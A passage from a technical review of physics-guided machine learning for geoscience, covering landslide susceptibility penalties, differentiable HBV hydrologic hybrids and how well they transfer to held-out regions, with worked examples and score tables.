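The most serious problem for a glacier without labels may be that the penalty can't separate thickness from average speed. Satellites measure speed at the surface, and where little sliding is expected, the method lets the average speed through the ice be as low as 73% of the surface speed. Mass conservation involves only speed times thickness, so the penalty is the same for ice 200 m thick moving at the full surface speed and ice 274 m thick moving at 73% of it. Position was also by far the most influential input. This is natural for a network that solves an equation in space, but coordinates can also act as a site identifier on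 glaciers with labels.

### Choosing the weight without labels in the target region

Like other settings, λ should be tuned on held-out regions. In Colorado, a modeller who tuned it on a random split would have used no penalty, which was the worst choice for a new ecoregion.

The best weight in one study is a poor guide to the best weight in another, because the penalties are measured on different scales. Pei and Qiu measure violation as a difference between probabilities, which can't exceed 1, while the terms in Steidl and colleagues' Svalbard study are in squared metres and squared metres per year. Steidl and colleagues chose weights that made these terms roughly equal in size, which is a reasonable start but ignores how accurate each law is.

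Expert judgement can replace some of the missing labels. Salis, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *Pure and Physics-Guided Deep Learning Approaches for Spatio-Temporal Groundwater Level Prediction*, modelled weekly water levels at 28 wells in Piedmont, in northern Italy. They computed the data error at the wells and the violation of the groundwater-flow equation on a 70 by 70 grid of unlabelled points. To weight these two terms, they checked scores on two later years and inspected maps of the predicted flow with hydrologists. The median NSE at the wells rose from 0.56 without physics to 0.80 with it. However, those scores come from further years at the same wells, and only the experts' opinion supports the maps between wells. Experts may also prefer a map because it looks like the region they know.

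At λ = 0 the result is the plain network, and in Colorado a large λ made the scores approach the formula's. A larger λ is therefore sensible if the formula beats the plain network on held-out regions, provided that the formula's inputs are as good in the target region. A modeller can also train with several values of λ and compare the maps of the target region. A few new labels would be most useful in places that change from safe to dangerous as λ changes, because the prediction there depends on a guessed value of λ.

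### How training goes wrong

**The loss terms can conflict.** Some landslides in Colorado happened at sites with a high factor of safety, where predicting a high risk fits the label but raises the penalty, so no weight satisfies both terms. In Piedmont, the violation of the flow equation fell early in training and then rose again, which Salis and colleagues attribute to conflict between terms or to noise. They also tried a penalty that allowed the aquifer to refill only in zones that experts had mapped. It lowered the median KGE from 0.59 to 0.50, and they suspect that the rule was too strict because rain and irrigation affect the aquifer almost everywhere.

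**The network finds a trivial solution.** Some solutions satisfy the law perfectly but are useless. A map that gives every slope the same risk has no wrongly ordered pairs, and a flat water table satisfies h″ = 0. Leiteritz and Pflüger (2021), in *How to Avoid Trivial Solutions in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, found networks that settled on such solutions and linked the problem to the number of points where the penalty applies. Labels normally rule these solutions out, but only nearby. According to *Mitigating Propagation Failures in Physics-informed Neural Networks using Retain-Resample-Release (R3) Sampling* (2022), the correct solution has to spread inwards from the edges where values are known. If interior points settle on a trivial solution first, it spreads to neighbouring points instead. Target regions far from any label are at particular risk.

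**The penalty enforces the law only at the sampled points.** Suppose the two wells in the aquifer are 1,000 m apart and the penalty applies every 100 m. The network could predict a level of 10 m for the first 900 m, then a sudden drop to 6 m just before the second well. This prediction matches both wells and is straight at every sampled point, so the data error and the violation are both zero, but the level halfway is 10 m instead of 8 m. *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting* (Andersen and Matsubara, 2026) plotted the violation between the sampled points and found this kind of overfitting behind well-known failures on standard test equations. The failures disappeared with regularisation, which discourages needlessly complicated functions.

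Modellers can check for this problem without labels by computing the violation at fresh points in the target region and comparing it with the violation at the training points. If it is much larger at the fresh points, the network has learned to obey the law mainly at the training points. Changing these points during training also helps prevent the problem. Neither step rules out a flat water table, which obeys the equation everywhere.

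### Feeding the factor of safety in as an input

A modeller can avoid the weight by calculating the factor of safety and giving it to the network as an extra input. This leaves the loss unchanged and works with any kind of model. In *Improving pixel-based regional landslide susceptibility mapping*, Wei, Gardoni and colleagues (2024) did this around the Three Gorges Reservoir in China, with a logistic regression model and a neural network for images. They removed inputs step by step and found that the best set was elevation, land cover and the factor of safety.

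Their reported gains come from other changes. The AUC in the testing region rose by about 4.2% when the logistic model also used data on the ground around each site, and by 5.5% when land-cover maps had a resolution of 30 m instead of 1,000 m. The factor of safety was among the final inputs, which suggests that it added information the other inputs lacked, but so was elevation, the input most likely to mislead the model in a new region.

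In the toy landslide model, let F be an extra input that is 1 where the formula predicts failure and 0 elsewhere. In the training region F equals both W and E, so the labels can't distinguish the three inputs. Training from zero weights gives each input a weight of 4/3, and the predicted probability of failure at the high, dry slope drops from 0.5 to 0.34. Adding F therefore helps here, whereas the ranking penalty would have had no effect. The improvement isn't guaranteed, because a network that starts out relying on elevation can ignore F and still fit every label.

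Wei and colleagues also used the physical model to choose which places to treat as safe. This avoids labelling unrecorded landslides as safe ground, but it makes the factor of safety look more useful than it is. If every safe site was picked for its high factor, the network will learn that a high factor means safety, whether or not that holds on real slopes. Test sites chosen by the same rule would appear to confirm this. A fair test needs safe sites chosen without the formula, such as slopes that surveyors found intact after a storm.

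## Letting a network set the parameters of a process model

In the Colorado, Gansu and Three Gorges landslide models, a formula calculated each site's factor of safety from estimated soil properties before training began, and a network made the final prediction. In a hybrid model, the network first estimates the soil properties, and the formula then uses them to make the prediction. The same arrangement works with any process model, meaning a set of equations that describes how a natural system behaves and has parameters to set for each place.

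Hydrologists have developed the idea furthest. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Differentiable, learnable, regionalized process-based models with multiphysical outputs*, built a hybrid for the CAMELS river basins that works in three steps:

1. An LSTM receives 35 attributes of a basin, such as its slope, soil and forest cover, along with its weather, and outputs the parameters of a process model.
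2. The process model uses those parameters, with daily rain, temperature and an estimate of how much water the air could take up, to calculate the river's flow.
3. The training program compares the calculated flow with the gauge record and adjusts the LSTM's weights to reduce the error.

For the third step, the program traces the flow error back through the process model to the network by automatic differentiation, which physics-informed networks also use to find how far they break an equation. The method works on any sequence of simple operations, so the modeller only has to write the process model in software that tracks the derivative of every operation. This is called differentiable programming, and hydrologists often call these hybrids differentiable models.

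### The stores in HBV

The process model here is HBV, a simple model developed in Sweden in the 1970s. It treats a basin as a set of stores that water flows between.

| Store | What enters | What leaves in a day |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Precipitation on cold days | Melt, in proportion to the degrees above a threshold temperature |
| Soil, holding S | Rain and meltwater, W | W × (S/F)^β towards the river; evaporation of E × (S/(LF))^γ; anything above F |
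| Upper store, holding U | Water that left the soil towards the river | Fast flow K₀(U − U₀) if U is above U₀; slower flow K₁U; up to a set amount into the lower store |
| Lower store, holding G | Water from the upper store | Slow flow K₂G |

F is the field capacity, the most water the soil can hold. E is the potential evaporation, the rate at which water would evaporate from wet ground, and L is the fraction of F above which evaporation reaches E. Neither power can exceed 1. The river's flow is the sum of the fast, slower and slow flows, spread over the following days to allow for travel time.

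The exponent β controls how readily partly filled soil sheds water. Because S/F is at most 1, a larger β means that less water goes to the river. Feng's team added a similar exponent, γ, for evaporation. In the original HBV, γ is fixed at 1.

### One day in the soil store

Suppose the soil can hold 200 mm and now holds 100 mm, and 20 mm of rain falls. With β = 2, the share of the rain that leaves towards the river is (100/200)² = 0.25, or 5 mm. The other 15 mm stays in the soil, which now holds 115 mm. If the potential evaporation is 3 mm, L is 0.75 and γ is 1, then 3 × 115/(0.75 × 200) = 2.3 mm evaporates, and 112.7 mm remains. The outflow, the evaporation and the water left in the soil add up to 5 + 2.3 + 112.7 = 120 mm, which equals the initial 100 mm plus the 20 mm of rain.

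With β = 3, only 2.5 mm leaves towards the river. Evaporation rises by just 0.05 mm that day, but the extra water in the soil will keep evaporating on later days. If 3 mm of rain falls every day and potential evaporation is also 3 mm a day, the soil store settles at a level where outflow and evaporation together equal the rain. With β = 2 it settles at 107 mm, and each day 0.86 mm runs off and 2.14 mm evaporates. With β = 3 it settles at 119 mm, and 0.63 mm runs off and 2.37 mm evaporates. The 0.23 mm a day that no longer runs off evaporates instead, because the model has no other outlet for the water. Fitting the flow therefore also affects the simulated evaporation, even if nobody has measured it.

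The same day shows how training sets β. Suppose the 5 mm of runoff reaches the river at once but the gauge recorded 3 mm, so the squared error is 4. Runoff is 20 × 0.5^β. At the current β, it falls at a rate of about 3.5 mm per unit of β and the squared error falls at about 14 per unit, so the program needs to raise β. Because β is an output of the network, the program continues the chain rule through the network and adjusts the weights that produced it. This also changes β in other basins with similar attributes, including those without a gauge.

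The network can set β without measurements of it, which would be hard to obtain. Feng's team point out that measurements exist for a few soil parameters in some places, but not for most other parameters. Hydrologists traditionally fit the parameters separately in each basin, but many combinations of parameters give nearly the same flow, a problem they call equifinality. Neighbouring basins can therefore end up with very different values. A single network trained on all basins together is more likely to give similar basins similar parameters.

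### Where the network can act

In *The suitability of differentiable, physics-informed machine learning hydrologic models for ungauged regions*, Feng, Beck and colleagues (2023) describe two limits on what a hybrid model can learn. A basin's attributes can affect the predicted flow only through HBV's parameters, and the model can produce only flows that HBV allows.

An LSTM that predicts flow directly has neither restriction. Most of its steps multiply all the inputs and its stored memory by large matrices, so elevation can combine with today's temperature or last month's rain in any way that lowers the training error. If high basins in the training region are wet, the LSTM can learn to add flow wherever the ground is high. In the hybrid, elevation might lower the field capacity or raise the melt rate, but it cannot add water. After a long drought the hybrid's stores are nearly empty, so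 it predicts low flow at any elevation.

The parameters also have limits. Poudel and Steinschneider (2026), in *An argument for parsimony in differentiable hydrologic models*, squeeze each network output into the range 0 to 1 and rescale it to a fixed range for that HBV parameter. The network therefore cannot produce a negative field capacity, even in an unfamiliar basin.

Feng and colleagues (2023) argue that these restrictions make the network learn a simpler relation, which is more likely to hold elsewhere. Their hybrid outscored an LSTM on regions left out of training. But the relation between attributes and parameters can still be spurious. In the earlier runoff example, a network that used height to predict the share of rain that runs off could apply a local pattern of soil depth to a region where it doesn't hold. A hybrid could make the same mistake when setting β, and every prediction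 would still conserve water. Poudel and Steinschneider suspect that the attributes serve largely to identify where a basin is.

### Fixed parameters, daily parameters and sixteen copies

In the original HBV, each parameter has one value per basin. The hybrid can also give some parameters a new value every day, and Feng's team tried this with β and γ because HBV leaves out some physical processes. In HBV, water in the lower store has no effect on how much rain runs off, whereas in a real basin, months of accumulated water can make the next storm produce a larger flood. HBV also has no vegetation, so it doesn't represent plants drawing more water in summer.

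The daily β fit this explanation. It was highest in October and lowest in March or April, so at the same soil wetness, more water reached the river after a wet winter. β followed the seasons less closely in hot Texas basins, where floods come mostly from downpours too intense for the ground to absorb.

Feng's team also ran 16 copies of HBV side by side, each with its own parameters, and averaged their flows. A basin can contain both bare rock and deep soil, and one set of parameters may not describe both. Suppose 20 mm of rain falls on two copies, one with β = 1 and the other with β = 6. When both soils are half full, the copies send 10 mm and 0.3 mm towards the river, an average of 5.2 mm. A single copy with β = 1.96 gives the same result. But when the soils are 80% full, the two copies average 10.6 mm and the single copy gives 12.9 mm, so no single β matches the pair at both levels.

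The 2022 study by Feng and colleagues scored several versions on later years at the basins used in training.

| Model | Median NSE |
|---|---|
| Original HBV, parameters set by the network | 0.628 |
| 16 copies with γ, fixed parameters | 0.694 |
| 16 copies, daily β and γ | 0.715 |
| LSTM without a process model | 0.72 |

Most of the improvement came from running several copies of the process model rather than from letting its parameters vary daily. Poudel and Steinschneider tested the effect of the copies separately on 531 CAMELS basins, using a plain network that reads only the basin attributes and so gives each basin parameters that do not change over time. One copy scored a median NSE of 0.63 on other years and 0.54 on held-out basins, while 16 copies scored 0.71 and 0.63. With an LSTM setting the parameters, a single copy did better (0.67 and 0.59), but the LSTM's advantage disappeared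 with 16 copies.

They also point out that "fixed" has been used loosely. When an LSTM sets the parameters, it reads a different stretch of weather in each training example, so the "fixed" values can change from one example to the next. In their tests the values mostly varied little, and updating them every 60 days, or even every day, gave no meaningful improvement over keeping one set. But this result may not apply to the earlier LSTM, which produced a new β and γ at every step, whereas theirs estimates one set of parameters from each stretch of weather.

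Letting parameters vary daily also weakens the constraint. In the one-day example, a network that could choose β each day could produce any flow from almost nothing to nearly all of the rain. Feng's team warn that if every parameter varied daily, the hybrid might become a kind of LSTM, and later experiments support that concern. The team advise keeping the parameters for groundwater drainage fixed, since the rock does not change with the weather.

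Using 16 copies of the process model makes its parameters harder to interpret. Poudel and Steinschneider's HBV has 20 parameters, so 16 copies need 320 per basin. The average of 16 field capacities is not the field capacity of any particular soil, and would be hard to compare with a measurement. A modeller who wants interpretable parameters might accept the lower score of a single copy.

### Inferring soil strength from a landslide map

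Dahal and Lombardo applied the same approach to the landslides caused by the 2015 Gorkha earthquake in Nepal. For each slope unit, which is roughly one side of a small valley, their network receives slope, terrain shape, rainfall, greenness, soil texture, geology and shaking strength. It outputs cohesion divided by the thickness of the sliding layer (C/t) and the friction angle φ. Four equations then turn these two soil properties into a probability of failure.

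The earthquake struck in the dry season, so Dahal and Lombardo assume that there was no water at the base of the layer. The factor of safety is then

FS = (C/t) / (ρg sin α) + tan φ / tan α,

where α is the slope angle, ρ is the density of the ground (2,300 kg per cubic metre everywhere) and g is the acceleration due to gravity. This is the dry version of the infinite-slope formula used in Colorado, with thickness measured at right angles to the slope. The critical acceleration, which is the weakest shaking that makes the layer slip, is

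a_c = (FS − 1) g sin α.

To estimate the Newmark displacement D, Dahal and Lombardo treat the layer as a rigid block on a ramp. An empirical formula gives D in centimetres from the peak acceleration of the ground, a_p:

log₁₀ D = 0.215 + log₁₀[(1 − a_c/a_p)^2.341 × (a_c/a_p)^(−1.438)].

The last equation turns the displacement into a probability centred on 5 cm, a common threshold for failure:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(5 − D)).

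For a 35° slope with φ = 33°, a cohesion of 5 kPa per metre of thickness and a peak acceleration of 0.6g, the factor of safety is 1.31 and the critical acceleration is 0.18g. The layer slides 4.0 cm, and the probability of failure is 0.27. Lowering the cohesion to 4 kPa per metre reduces the factor of safety only slightly, to 1.24, but increases the sliding to 7.6 cm and the probability of failure to 0.93. The landslide map therefore gives the network a strong signal about soil strength, even though it records only whether each slope unit failed.

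However, that signal cannot always separate the two properties. On this slope, a cohesion of 4 kPa per metre with a friction angle of 35.1° gives the same factor of safety, and so the same probability, as 5 kPa per metre with 33°. Slopes of different steepness could help separate them, but only if the network assigns those slopes similar soil properties.

Dahal and Lombardo trained the hybrid on 70% of the slope units, tuned it on 15% and tested it on the remaining 15%, where the AUC was 0.87. In ten-fold cross-validation, the AUC ranged from 0.86 to 0.90 with random folds and from 0.69 to 0.89 with spatial folds. On the spatial fold where the hybrid did worst (0.69), their earlier network without physics had scored 0.58. The hybrid also largely avoided the earlier network's many false predictions of landslides in the south-east of the area.

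This is encouraging, but the comparison is with a separately published model rather than the same network without the equations, so other differences between the models could explain part of the gain. All the folds also come from one earthquake in one mountain range. A year later, in the conference abstract *Towards Physics-Informed Neural Network for Earthquake Induced Landslide Modelling*, Dahal and Lombardo (2025) still say that further studies are needed before the model can be used for rapid prediction.

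The inferred soil maps are harder to assess. Dahal and Lombardo retrained the model 50 times on random halves of the data. The median friction angles were higher in the upper Himalaya, where rock is exposed, and lower where slopes had failed. All values fell within accepted ranges, but the paper does not compare them with soil tests from the area. The maps of the 5th and 95th percentiles were nearly uniform, which suggests the data do not determine local values very precisely.

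### Handing one step to a calculation

A physical calculation can also be placed between two networks. *Resolving Extreme Data Scarcity by Explicit Physics Integration* (Pelzer, Verburg and colleagues, 2026) predicts how heat from 100 groundwater heat pumps spreads beneath Munich. Groundwater carries the heat for kilometres over decades, and a network that uses only a small neighbourhood around each point cannot predict its spread over that distance.

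The first network predicts the speed and direction of the groundwater from the water pressure, the pump locations and how easily water passes through the ground (its permeability). A standard numerical solver then traces the path of the water from each pump in 10,000 one-day steps. The second network uses these paths to predict the temperature. Both networks only need to learn local relations, so Pelzer's team could cut a single simulation into more than 20,000 overlapping patches for training.

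On artificial permeability maps, the method trained on one simulation had an average error of 0.09°C on a new simulation, compared with 0.19°C for a standard image network trained on the same data. A standard network needed 73 simulations to reach 0.05°C. The two methods differed more in the shape of the plumes they predicted. When the standard network was trained on one simulation, about 11% of the heated cells in its predictions had no connection to any pump, compared with 0.09% for the other method.

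Pelzer's team then turned to permeability maps based on boreholes around Munich. They trained on three simulations, validated on a fourth, and used a larger one to test scaling. The average error on the validation simulation was 0.08°C. But they changed some settings and retrained the networks on the new maps, so they did not test whether a model trained in one place works in another. The temperature labels came from a simulator rather than ground measurements, and the team ran no standard networks on these maps for comparison.

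Unlike in Feng's hybrid, the two networks learn separately, and the simulator provides the water velocities as labels. When the team trained the second network on the first one's predicted velocities, the paths no longer lined up with the simulated temperatures and the plumes broke into fragments. A physical calculation therefore doesn't remove the errors of the network before it, and even a small error in velocity can send a path around the wrong side of a patch of clay.

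### What the user gets besides flow

An LSTM trained on river flow outputs only river flow. A hybrid also calculates snow, soil moisture, stored groundwater and evaporation, which a user can inspect or compare with other data. Feng's team compared the evaporation with estimates from the MODIS satellite instrument, which they had not used in training. The median correlation was 0.85 for the version with daily parameters and 0.79 for the original HBV.

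Comparing the hybrid's evaporation with the satellite estimate is a useful but weak check. Evaporation rises every summer, and so does the potential evaporation that the hybrid takes as an input, so even a crude model would show some correlation. The satellite estimate also comes partly from an equation. Feng's team compared the share of flow that comes from the lower store with a separate estimate and found a correlation of 0.75 across basins. They call this unsurprising, because the other estimate comes from the same flow records.

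The network can also produce parameters for places without a gauge. *Hourly U.S.-wide flood simulation beyond the limits of traditional and data-driven models* (2026) describes a newer HBV hybrid that maps field capacity and the roughness of river channels across the contiguous United States, in units of about 7 square kilometres. Once trained, the hybrid produces these maps in a few minutes, whereas older methods could take years. Field capacities are larger in the dry interior West than in the humid East, which makes physical sense. But there are few measurements to check the values against, and different parameters can produce the same flow.

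### What the process model gets wrong

The hybrid also has the flaws of its process model. HBV conserves water, so, like the mass-conserving LSTM, it cannot correct a rainfall record that is too low. When Feng and colleagues switched rainfall datasets in their 2023 tests on randomly held-out basins, the hybrid's median NSE rose from 0.64 to 0.69, while the LSTM's rose only from 0.65 to 0.66. They suspect that the first dataset had a larger bias, which the LSTM could partly learn to correct. In a region with poor rainfall data, the hybrid may lose much of its advantage.

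Groundwater is another weak point, because HBV's lower store releases the same fraction of its water every day. At 1% a day, it takes 69 days to halve, whether full or nearly empty, but a real aquifer may drain quickly at first and then slowly. The network can choose a different percentage for each basin but cannot change the shape of the curve. At held-out basins, neither model predicted ten-year trends in low flow well, but the LSTM did better than the hybrid. Since the hybrid conserves water, whatever it releases in a flood is gone by the dry season. Training also gives more weight to floods, because their errors are larger.

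A better process model can remove some of these flaws. Xia (2026), in *From hydrological laws to catchment models*, started with a simple water-conserving model and, with the help of AI agents, added processes where its predictions fell short. The resulting model has 35 parameters per basin, and no network supplies daily values. Its median NSE was 0.765 on 593 US basins in years outside the training period, compared with 0.751 and 0.754 for two LSTMs with the same inputs. In Britain it scored 0.863, and the LSTMs scored 0.869 and 0.862. Averaging three LSTMs worked slightly better than averaging several copies of Xia's model. These scores come from basins the models had trained on, so they show that the equations can describe a river's behaviour, but not that the parameters can be predicted for a river without a gauge.

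## River-flow results when whole regions are left out

The 2022 hybrid nearly matched an LSTM at basins that both had trained on. Feng and colleagues (2023) ran a harder test, the kind a modeller needs when a region has no gauges. They again used an LSTM to set the parameters of the HBV process model. They trained the hybrid on the 671 CAMELS basins and scored it on 531 of them, excluding those with unclear boundaries.

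The held-out-basin test used ten-fold cross-validation with the basins grouped at random. The held-out-region test divided the contiguous United States into seven continuous regions and left out one at a time. Training and testing covered the same ten years, from October 1989 to September 1999, so both tests measure transfer in space, not changes over time. The study ran each test twice, once with the Maurer daily weather dataset and once with Daymet. These are the median NSE scores, with the hybrid's β and γ varying daily.

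| Test | LSTM, Maurer | Hybrid, Maurer | LSTM, Daymet | Hybrid, Daymet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out basins | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Held-out regions | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Loss | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

The hybrid beat the LSTM in held-out regions with both datasets, and its accuracy fell roughly half as much as the LSTM's in the move to those regions. The gain is modest, though. At a basin with the median score, an NSE of 0.59 instead of 0.55 means a typical error about 5% smaller, and 0.62 instead of 0.55 means one about 8% smaller. The KGE scores differ more, with 0.61 for the hybrid and 0.52 for the LSTM on Maurer, and 0.63 and 0.51 on Daymet. KGE gives more direct weight to average flow, where the water balance probably helps most.

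Part of the gain depends on letting the parameters change daily. With fixed parameters and Maurer weather, the hybrid's median NSE was 0.56, only 0.01 above the LSTM's. Feng's team expected the daily version to overfit in some cases because it is more flexible, but in the United States it did at least as well as the fixed one in most comparisons.

The LSTM in this test was not the strongest available. Feng's team gave both models the same data and training period and did not tune the settings to maximise each score. They note that an LSTM improves when it uses several rainfall datasets at once, or when a modeller averages the predictions of several trained copies. Their LSTM also received all 35 basin attributes at every time step. In Heudorfer's experiments such attributes mostly helped an LSTM recognise familiar basins, so an LSTM without them would have been a useful extra baseline.

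### What the two rainfall datasets imply

In held-out basins, the LSTM beat the hybrid by 0.01 with Maurer rainfall data, but the hybrid beat the LSTM by 0.03 with Daymet. Holding out whole regions instead of basins shifted the comparison towards the hybrid by 0.04 or 0.05. Switching from Maurer to Daymet, the better rainfall data, shifted it towards the hybrid by almost as much, 0.03 or 0.04.

Unlike the LSTM, the hybrid cannot correct for rain that the record missed. A correction learned in one region might fail in another, where the errors are different, but this is probably not the main reason the LSTM does worse in a new region. If it were, the LSTM should have lost more with the more biased dataset, yet its losses were similar, at 0.10 with Maurer and 0.11 with Daymet.

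Regions with few river gauges often have few rain gauges too. Both datasets cover the United States, where weather records are dense by world standards, so even the hybrid's smaller lead of 0.04 may be optimistic for a poorly measured region. A modeller can roughly estimate this risk without flow labels from the target region by training the hybrid once on each of two rainfall datasets and comparing the yearly flows the two versions predict there. If the predictions differ by 20%, the rainfall data matter more than the choice between a hybrid and an LSTM.

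### Trends over ten years

The two models differed far more in predicting whether rivers were rising or falling over the decade. Feng's team measured high flow in each basin and year as the flow that the river exceeded on only 2% of days. They fitted a line through each basin's ten yearly values and compared the simulated slopes with the observed ones across all basins using R², which is 1 for a perfect match.

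| Trend | LSTM, held-out basins | LSTM, held-out regions | Hybrid, held-out regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly average flow | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| High flow | 0.76 | 0.27 | about 0.77 |

In held-out regions, the LSTM underestimated the trends of rivers that were getting much wetter, and its predictions levelled off where the observed trends kept climbing. The water balance probably explains much of the hybrid's advantage. If a wet basin where evaporation is already at its limit gets 100 mm more rain a year than it did a decade earlier, HBV cannot evaporate the extra water, so almost all of it flows to the river once the stores fill. An LSTM has no such rule, so it may underestimate the increase in flow if its training regions included few basins with strong wetting trends.

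The LSTM predicted high-flow trends as well as the hybrid did at basins it had trained on (0.87 to 0.88), so its weakness appears only when the region is left out of training.

The gap between 0.27 and 0.77 overstates the difference at a typical basin. The team measured trends in cubic metres per second per year, and trends in average flow ranged from about −2 to 10, so a few large rivers with strong trends can dominate R². Ten years is also a short period for a trend, and the models were trained on weather from the same ten years at other basins. The result is still relevant to floods, because underestimating the trend does damage on large rivers that are getting wetter.

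Low flow is the exception, with every model's R² for low-flow trends below 0.40 even in held-out basins. HBV's groundwater store, described earlier, explains some of the hybrid's poor results, but other causes affect all the models. Maps contain little reliable information about how water moves underground, reservoirs alter low flows more than high ones, and the trends are so small that a slight absolute error lowers the R² sharply.

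### Why the hybrid lost less

Feng's team attribute the result to stable parameters. They mapped β, the exponent that controls how readily soil sheds water, with each basin in training, with the basin held out, and with its whole region held out. The national pattern was similar in all three maps. Holding out single basins changed a few isolated values, for instance in New Mexico, and holding out regions changed more, including in the Dakotas, North Carolina and Florida. If the network produces nearly the same parameters without training on a region, the simulated flow there cannot change much either.

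The argument is sound but limited. Nobody has measured β, so the maps can show only that the network's answers are consistent. A network that gave every dry basin the same wrong value would produce equally stable maps. The maps also average over 16 copies of HBV, which could hide changes in individual copies.

The simulated evaporation also changed little. Its median correlation with the satellite estimate stayed at about 0.84 whether the basin was used in training, held out, or in a held-out region. As in the earlier comparison, much of this agreement comes from potential evaporation, which the network doesn't control.

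The hybrid had no clear lead in two of the seven regions, both in the middle of the country. The two models did equally badly in one of them, the Southern Great Plains, which has frequent flash floods and karst, a limestone landscape where water disappears into underground channels. The hybrid's lead was largest in three other regions, including the Northwest. Feng's team say the reason is unclear, but they guess that those regions have varied landscapes and that leaving them out of training hurts an LSTM more than leaving out a uniform prairie. Seven regions are too few to test that guess.

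### From one continent to another

In 2024, Feng, Beck and colleagues extended the comparison to 3,753 basins worldwide in *Deep Dive into Hydrologic Simulations at Global Scale*. They used a rainfall product that merges gauge, satellite and weather-model data. Besides the LSTM, they included a traditional benchmark from earlier work, which calculates HBV's parameters from basin attributes with linear formulas. They first held out random basins, then ran a much harder test that held out every basin on a continent.

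| Test (median KGE) | LSTM | Hybrid | Traditional method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out basins, worldwide | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Europe held out | 0.52 | 0.58 | No result |
| South America held out | 0.28 | 0.31 | No result |

The abstract gives scores of 0.64 for the hybrid and 0.46 for the traditional method in the same sentence as its claim that the hybrid beats the LSTM in ungauged regions, so a reader could easily mistake the scores for evidence of that claim. These scores come from held-out basins, where the LSTM scored higher than both. The large gap between them shows how much a neural network improves on linear formulas for setting parameters. It is not evidence about the effect of the physics, because every model in that comparison except the LSTM uses HBV.

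The hybrid's lead appeared when a whole continent was left out of training. In Europe it was 0.06, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.01 in a paired test across basins). In South America it was 0.03, but the models scored poorly there even when trained on the continent's data, and some of its gauge records appear to contain data-processing errors. The version with parameters that change daily did worse there than the version with fixed ones, which Feng's team attribute to overfitting. Daily parameters had helped in held-out regions of the United States, so both versions are worth testing.

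Both models also had weaknesses that don't show up in the held-out averages. Feng's team compared the models' performance across climates, testing them on basins they had trained on but in different years.

- **Cold and polar basins.** The median KGE in polar basins was 0.81 for the LSTM and 0.62 for the hybrid, and in cold basins it was 0.78 and 0.71. HBV has no glaciers and no frozen soil. Snow gauges also miss snow that the wind carries past them, so the recorded snowfall is too low, and a model that conserves water cannot add the rest. On the northern Great Plains, thousands of small wetlands fill up and then spill into one another, which HBV doesn't represent either.
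- **Arid basins.** All the models did worst here. The flow from HBV's lower store shrinks but never stops, while many desert rivers run dry for months. Daily rainfall totals also blur the short, violent storms that cause desert floods.
- **Heavily managed basins.** HBV has no dams, canals or irrigation. Feng's team suspect that this explains poor results in a densely farmed part of Brazil.

The LSTM's lead in polar basins came from training on records of those same rivers. An LSTM that was never trained on a glacier-fed river may not do better than HBV on one. The held-out-continent results don't show whether it would, because they are not broken down by climate. But the hybrid's weaknesses are easy to predict before training, since a modeller can see which processes its equations lack.

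### Averaging the two models

If the LSTM and the hybrid make different mistakes, averaging their predictions can reduce the error. Suppose a river carries 10 units of water, the LSTM predicts 13 and the hybrid predicts 8. The average is 10.5, which is closer to the true flow than either prediction. Averaging helps much less when both models err in the same direction, as two LSTMs trained on the same data often do.

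Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Ensembling differentiable process-based and data-driven models with diverse meteorological forcing datasets*, tested this on the same 531 basins and seven regions. They trained an LSTM and an updated hybrid separately on three weather datasets (Daymet, Maurer and NLDAS) and averaged the six simulations with equal weights. They repeated every run with three sets of random starting weights. The LSTM used the settings of a published benchmark, which partly addresses the concern about the weaker LSTM in 2023. With the same weather data, the hybrid still scored higher in held-out regions, with a median NSE of 0.59 to 0.62 against 0.55 to 0.58 for the LSTM.

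Adding the hybrids to the average of the LSTMs helped most in held-out regions. The fair baseline is the average of the three LSTMs, because averaging any set of models helps somewhat. At basins used in training, adding the three hybrids raised the median NSE from 0.808 to 0.818. The gain was 0.02 to 0.03 in held-out basins and 0.04 to 0.07 in held-out regions, depending on which weather datasets went into the average. With all three datasets, the median NSE in held-out regions rose from 0.656 to 0.701, the highest yet for this test on these basins.

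The three hybrids without any LSTM scored 0.685 in held-out regions, so adding the LSTMs to the average improved the score by less than 0.02. Someone who can run only one kind of model in a region without gauges would lose little accuracy by choosing the hybrid. However, one hybrid takes about 21 hours to train, compared with 5 for one LSTM on the same processor.

Li and colleagues explain the gain with the bias and variance discussed earlier. An LSTM tends to have low bias and high variance, so its errors change with the data and the starting weights. A hybrid has less variance but more bias, because HBV's equations push its errors the same way each time. The team also found that averaging LSTMs trained on one dataset each beat training a single LSTM on all three (0.808 to 0.797 at basins used in training). The single LSTM, which had held the previous record, performed much worse in held-out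 regions because the extra input data gave it more patterns to learn that did not hold elsewhere.

Equal weights matter for a region without labels because they can be set without observed flows. Li's team got higher scores with the best weights for each basin, but needed the observed flows from the test period to calculate them. Even with averaging, many basins on the Great Plains had an NSE of only 0.3 to 0.4. The team list dams, dry climates and varied geology among the remaining problems.

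### What other groups found

These three studies come from overlapping teams around Chaopeng Shen at Pennsylvania State University. Shen and Kathryn Lawson declare a financial interest in HydroSapient, which could benefit from the 2023 and 2025 results. The university has reviewed the interest, and the code and data are public, so there's no reason to dismiss the findings. But results from other groups deserve extra weight, and they are less favourable to the hybrid.

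Lee and Kim (2025), in *A comparative assessment of a hybrid approach*, treated all 671 CAMELS basins as ungauged and compared the same three types of model. The LSTM had the highest mean KGE (0.57), followed by HBV with parameters transferred from other basins (0.46) and the hybrid (0.41).

KGE has no lower limit, so a few very bad basins can greatly lower the mean. If a river in a dry basin averages 0.01 mm a day and a model predicts 0.05, the ratio of the averages is 5, and that error alone lowers the KGE to −3 or below. With four basins at 0.7 and one at −3, the mean is −0.04 and the median is 0.7. Lee and Kim found that failures were most pronounced in arid regions, and that the hybrid's main fault was that it could not bring low flows below a certain level. They blame both systematic errors in the parameters from the network and HBV's groundwater store. A few very bad dry basins may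 therefore be much of the reason the hybrid came last.

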